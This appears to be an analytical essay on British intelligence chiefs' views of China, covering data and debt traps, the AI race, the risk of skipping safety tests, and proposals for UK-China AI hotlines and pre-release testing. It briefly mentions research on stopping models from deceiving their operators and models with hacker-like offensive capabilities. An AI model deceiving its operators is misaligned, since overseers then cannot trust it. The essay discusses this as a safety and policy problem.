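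The nearest independent support comes from Taiwan. Reuters' *Politics, health collided in Taiwan's tortured BioNTech vaccine talks* describes a draft contract from Fosun, a Chinese company that held the regional sales rights to the German BioNTech vaccine. The draft would have let Fosun audit the vaccination process, collect data and interview vaccine recipients, which Reuters thought more like a clinical trial than a mass vaccination programme. The final contract reportedly omitted these clauses. Fosun had based the draft on its deal with Hong Kong. According to The Standard's *Hong Kong says no personal data shared in vaccine deal with Fosun*, the Hong Kong government denied that its contract let anyone collect personal data.

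The episode shows that a Chinese seller asked for this sort of access. But it is weak support for a claim about China's own vaccines, because the buyer got the request dropped and the vaccine was German.

Whether Moore's alarm was justified depends on what he meant by "vaccination data-sets". Every manufacturer needs some information about side effects once a vaccine is in wide use. In January 2021, Israel agreed to give the American company Pfizer data on its vaccination campaign, and Pfizer supplied doses early. The agreement covered anonymous totals, and Israel published most of the text. Moore's alarm was excessive if countries that bought Chinese vaccines sent similar totals, but he was describing a serious loss of control if they sent named medical records to the Chinese state.

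For now the claim rests on Moore's word. Carter and Carter note that Chinese companies often insist on secrecy in their contracts with foreign governments. Huawei's surveillance deal in Mauritius required the police to invoke confidentiality when campaigners asked about it. Because of such secrecy, readers cannot tell how many countries Moore meant by "often".

### Debt traps

Moore paired the data trap with the debt trap, but he was more tentative about the debt trap. He told the BBC that China used its economic policies to "sometimes, I think, get people on the hook".

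The usual example of a debt trap is Hambantota, a port in Sri Lanka that Chinese loans helped to build and that a Chinese company leased for 99 years in 2017. In *The Atlantic* in February 2021, nine months before Moore spoke, Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire, American scholars of Chinese finance, disputed the standard account that China seized the port over an unpaid loan. They argued that Sri Lanka was short of foreign currency, largely because of its debts to other lenders, and leased the port to raise cash. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in Kenya in January 2022 that people who did not want Africa to develop had invented the debt trap. He was not replying to Moore in particular.

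A borrower can become dependent on China even though the research undermines the idea that China lends in order to seize assets. A government that borrows from a Chinese bank to buy a Chinese surveillance system owes the bank money for years, and during that time it probably needs the Chinese companies that supplied the cameras to repair and update them.

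## Competing with China while cooperating on AI safety

Moore wanted Britain to compete with China on AI while cooperating with it on safety, despite his worries about surveillance and dependence. In Prague in July 2023, he said that MI6 and its allies meant to "win the race to master the ethical and safe use of AI", and shortly afterwards he expressed hope that countries might still agree on global coordination. In Istanbul two years later, he named "secure AI" as a field in which China has "a huge and welcome role to play".

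### What he endorsed and what he wanted to win

In the Prague speech, Moore also praised the aims of China's draft AI regulations, which he listed as veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. "I can only say: we agree," he said, then asked that the "fine words" become a reality. The praise was partly a criticism, since he had just accused the Chinese authorities of suppressing inconvenient truths.

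China's internet regulator had published the draft in April 2023. It required developers to guarantee those four qualities in the data they used to train generative AI, which produces text or pictures. It also required the models' output to reflect "core socialist values" and do nothing to subvert state power. No model's output can be objective about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and also meet both of those requirements. Moore was also slightly out of date, because the regulator had issued the final rules six days before he spoke. Under those rules, developers only had to take effective steps to improve the four qualities.

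In Istanbul, Moore spoke of secure AI without criticizing China, listing it with climate change and world trade as part of what he called the global commons. He didn't explain what "secure AI" covered or what China should do about it. He added that Beijing must follow the rules of non-interference that it promotes in public.

Taken literally, the race in the Prague sentence is compatible with cooperation. It is a race to use AI ethically and safely, and Britain would lose nothing if China learned to do that too. But a spy service also wants the most capable models it can get. Moore expected ministers to ask MI6 for intelligence on how hostile states were using AI in "damaging, reckless and unethical ways", and that work is easier with better tools than those states have. The race therefore tends to become one for the best AI, in which one side's gain can be the other's loss.

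### What rivals can afford to share

Some knowledge about AI helps whoever holds it at a rival's expense. No government will give away a better method for spotting missile launchers in satellite pictures, for example. Other knowledge is more useful when everybody has it. If a Chinese or American laboratory finds a way to stop a model from deceiving its operators, Britain is safer when laboratories in both countries use it.

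Many cases fall in between. Testers need to know a good deal about making biological weapons to check whether a model can help someone make one, and a detailed report of how the model failed could show its developer how to make it more dangerous. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues assessed research areas by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, give the rival a disproportionate gain, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They thought the more suitable areas included shared protocols and verification methods, which let each side check that the other is keeping a promise.

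Governments have mostly started with commitments that require the least sacrifice. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

Singapore held a second international exchange on AI safety research in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. British and Chinese officials met in Beijing the same month and agreed to deepen cooperation on governing AI, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). The Chinese co-chair runs the foreign ministry's arms control department, which suggests that Beijing regards AI at least partly as an international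 security problem.

### When haste cuts into safety

Cooperation of this kind could still fail if developers skip precautions to finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team can give up some safety for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, less obviously, how much they know about one another's progress.

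A simpler example shows why enmity matters. Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster if its developer tests it fully and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Full testing takes so long that a rival, which also tests fully, will win. The developer values winning safely at 100 and a disaster at 0.

- If the developer skips the tests, it wins, and its expected score is 90 percent of 100, or 90.
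- If it runs the tests and scores the rival's safe victory at 95, its expected score is 98 percent of 95, or about 93, so it runs them.
- If it scores the rival's safe victory at 60, testing is worth only about 59, so it skips them.

The tipping point is about 92, so a developer that considers a rival's safe victory even a tenth worse than its own will take the bigger risk. Politicians and spy chiefs who describe the rival's victory as a calamity push developers towards that choice, even if the description is fair.

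The best safety argument for trying to stay ahead of China is that a big enough lead leaves time for testing. A developer that is six months ahead can spend four months on tests and still win. But an American laboratory's closest rival is usually another American laboratory, so a national lead doesn't give any one company time to spare.

### The American case for staying ahead

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis believes the winner of the AI race will set the global standard for technology, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of a Washington conference published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The White House had made the same argument in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

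The plan calls for faster approval of data centres and for exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to allies. It would also tighten Washington's October 2022 export controls on chips. Officials would explore location checks built into advanced chips, which could reveal smuggling, and close gaps in the rules on parts for chip-making machines. The plan addresses some safety risks by supporting research into how models work internally and government tests of national security risks. But it also aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI, which is hard to reconcile with the "huge and welcome role" Moore sees for China.

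Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a fuller argument for the chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that China would need millions of chips to match the strongest future models. If it couldn't get them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such models for a while, and because AI can help build better AI, they might make that lead last. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the policy, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

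The controls seem to have hurt China, which is short of chips, but Chinese models are close enough to American ones that the controls do not seem to have produced the lead Amodei had in mind. Washington has also wavered on them. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

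Success would also carry a risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state saw a rival about to gain permanent dominance through AI, it would have good reason to sabotage the attempt. Schmidt also founded the think tank that hosted Ellis.

### Doubts about the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the story of an AI race is poorly supported and harmful. His earlier paper with Stephen Cave, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguishes three dangers. Talk of a race can do damage even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and makes caution look like weakness. An actual race also tempts competitors to neglect safety, and winning it could give one group far too much power.

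In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national sprint towards superintelligence, and that Americans could provoke one by acting as though it existed. Beijing's plans give his argument some support. The "AI Plus" policy that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 mainly aims to get factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, with a target of 70 percent adoption of certain products by 2027.

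Among Chinese companies, however, DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known laboratories, openly aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. With Chinese models now only months behind, it is hard to deny that some sort of race is under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh's other claim has held up better. Close competition between companies doesn't prove that one state will win permanently, and a government that assumes one will is going to find it harder to agree on anything with the other side.

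Moore's Prague sentence is a mild example of race language because he linked it to ethics and safety. His listeners may have forgotten that qualification, since "win the race" is easier to remember than the rest of the sentence.

### Britain tries to do both

In November 2023, less than four months after the Prague speech, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took a similarly mixed approach at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park. He invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss, who argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out one of the world's leading AI powers.

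China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. On the second day, Britain and a smaller group of friendly governments backed a plan, without China, to test new models before release.

This suited everyone at the time, but it left out the most useful kind of cooperation, because a test that only Western governments support does nothing about a dangerous model from Hangzhou. Still, Sunak got China to acknowledge the problem in public, which a summit of allies could not have done.

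Britain has since continued to compete with China while cooperating with it on AI safety. In January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said "We are in a race for the future" while making the case for British growth (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*). On 27 May, a week after the dialogue in Beijing, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke at Bletchley Park of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead of China (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China*).

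Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues for more engagement. It advises Britain not to copy any tighter American limits on Chinese AI, because a ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the big American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate by A16Z, an American investment firm, that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It also predicts that technical credibility, which Britain's AI Security Institute has built by testing models, will matter more than competition in governing the most advanced systems. That credibility matters only if Chinese developers give the institute access.

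### Jeremy Fleming's darker account

Other British intelligence chiefs also worried about Chinese technology. In October 2022 Jeremy Fleming, then head of GCHQ, gave RUSI's annual security lecture, titled *If China is the question, what is the answer?* He said that China wanted to create "client economies and governments" and that countries buying its technology risked "mortgaging the future" because of hidden costs.

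This resembles the data trap Moore had described the year before, but Fleming explained the mechanisms in more detail. A Chinese digital currency could let Beijing monitor people's transactions and escape sanctions like those the West had imposed on Russia. The BeiDou satellite network could give China a hold over countries that relied on it for navigation. Fleming thought that China's leaders feared their own citizens, and that this fear, combined with the country's strength, drove them to seek control through technology. He wanted Britain and its allies to invest in their own science and offer other countries a better choice.

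Moore rarely went into such detail, but he differed in giving Beijing a part in the solution, first by agreeing with its draft rules and later by welcoming its role in secure AI. The comparison is a little unfair to Fleming, who spoke seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when diplomats hardly discussed AI safety and there was no summit for him to support.

### Why Moore sounded softer

In 2021 Moore talked about data traps and pouring money into technology for leverage. In his September 2025 speech in Istanbul, he wanted "a respectful and constructive relationship" and didn't mention data traps. The change is smaller than these quotations make it look. Even in 2021 he told the BBC that he was not seeking an "adversarial relationship" with China, according to the Jersey Evening Post. The Istanbul speech also included one of his harshest charges, that Chinese diplomatic support, chemicals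 for shells and electronics for missiles had kept Vladimir Putin from concluding that peace was his best option.

After September 2025, when Moore no longer spoke for the government, he struck much the same balance on China as he had in 2021. In Bloomberg's *Richard Moore Was Paid to Steal Secrets, Not Solve Mysteries*, the podcast of his interview that November, he called Chinese spying and cyberattacks against Britain "pretty relentless", but also thought it right for China to have an appropriate embassy in London. If he had changed his mind about China, one would expect him to have sounded milder still by then.

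Government policy explains more of the change. Moore drew on ministers' words about China in both Prague and Paris. Shortly before the Paris speech, Keir Starmer had met Xi at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro and asked for relations that were "consistent, durable, respectful". Moore used the word "respectful" in Istanbul ten months later. But the government did not soften its position on AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called AI the century's "defining competitive advantage" (Kyle, 2025, *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*). Ministers wanted both better relations with Beijing and a larger share of the AI business, and Moore's courteous tone reflected the first aim.

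The audience probably mattered least. A warning about China suited the technology companies he was courting in 2021 and the Americans at Aspen, while the Istanbul speech was mostly about Russia, which left little room for one. But in Prague he made his hopeful remarks about coordination in the same speech where he talked about the race and the data trap. He also kept his measured tone before Americans in February 2026, when he called Russia and Iran rogue, declining regimes and described China as a complex, major emerging power, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence* (2026).

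A single speech can also mislead about tone because of its subject. In a December 2025 speech, Blaise Metreweli gave China one breezy line, which International Intrigue's *A spy chief’s dark outlook* attributed to her focus on Russia rather than to any softening. The same caution applies to Moore's two paragraphs in Istanbul.

### From winning the race to slowing it

Moore's view of AI has changed more than his view of China. At an American summit on AI and intelligence in April 2026, he argued that rivalry with China and the war in Ukraine were distracting governments from the global commons, and that the unchecked use of AI in war would remain a threat until countries could reach agreements, according to SCSP (2026). He also explained how AI shortens the time between picking up information on a battlefield and acting on it, a change that leaves less time to notice mistakes.

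Later, at a conference for financial risk managers, Moore went further and said he wanted developers to hold back while governments and businesses dealt with models that can act like super-powered hackers, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. "We have got to find a way of slowing things down just enough," he said, Risk.net reported in *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*. He expected Chinese models to be "in exactly the same space".

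That last point makes his proposal much harder to carry out. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up and the dangerous capability would arrive anyway, perhaps a few months later. That delay would help defenders repair their software, so a short pause by the leading companies could still be worthwhile, but a longer one would need Beijing's agreement. Moore had told Bloomberg that he worried about miscalculation when senior Chinese and American officials stopped meeting during the pandemic, and he welcomed a recent meeting between Trump and Xi.

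### Metreweli's proposals in Doha

At the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026, Metreweli was more specific about China's "role". According to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026), she accepted that China challenges Britain's security but said the two countries could still agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and the principle that humans must stay in control. She also said the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in managing AI's risks.

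She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and to keep a human at the point of decision as systems become more autonomous.

Metreweli's argument for testing before release is strongest for the open-weight models in which China leads. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said. If someone finds a dangerous capability in such a model after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody can remove the old one from the computers that already hold it.

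Independent testing is possible, at least where a company wants it. Lin reports that in October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can make it withhold certain kinds of information. Few evaluators could do this across the whole industry. Metreweli said that Britain's AI Security Institute receives 0.004 percent of what the world spends on AI (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release*).

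A hotline is for the cases that testing misses. Suppose criminals use a downloaded Chinese model to shut down British hospitals, and the early evidence points to China. British officials would want to ask Beijing quickly whether it was responsible and what the developer knew about the model. Without a way to ask, they might retaliate against the wrong party.

According to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026), Metreweli announced no agreement or timetable. The Bletchley declaration had not set up a hotline either. Like Moore, she spoke in line with her government's position. ABC News reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had warned the same week that AI could outpace human control, and that Metreweli said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement.

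A hotline also helps only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, but Beijing declined.
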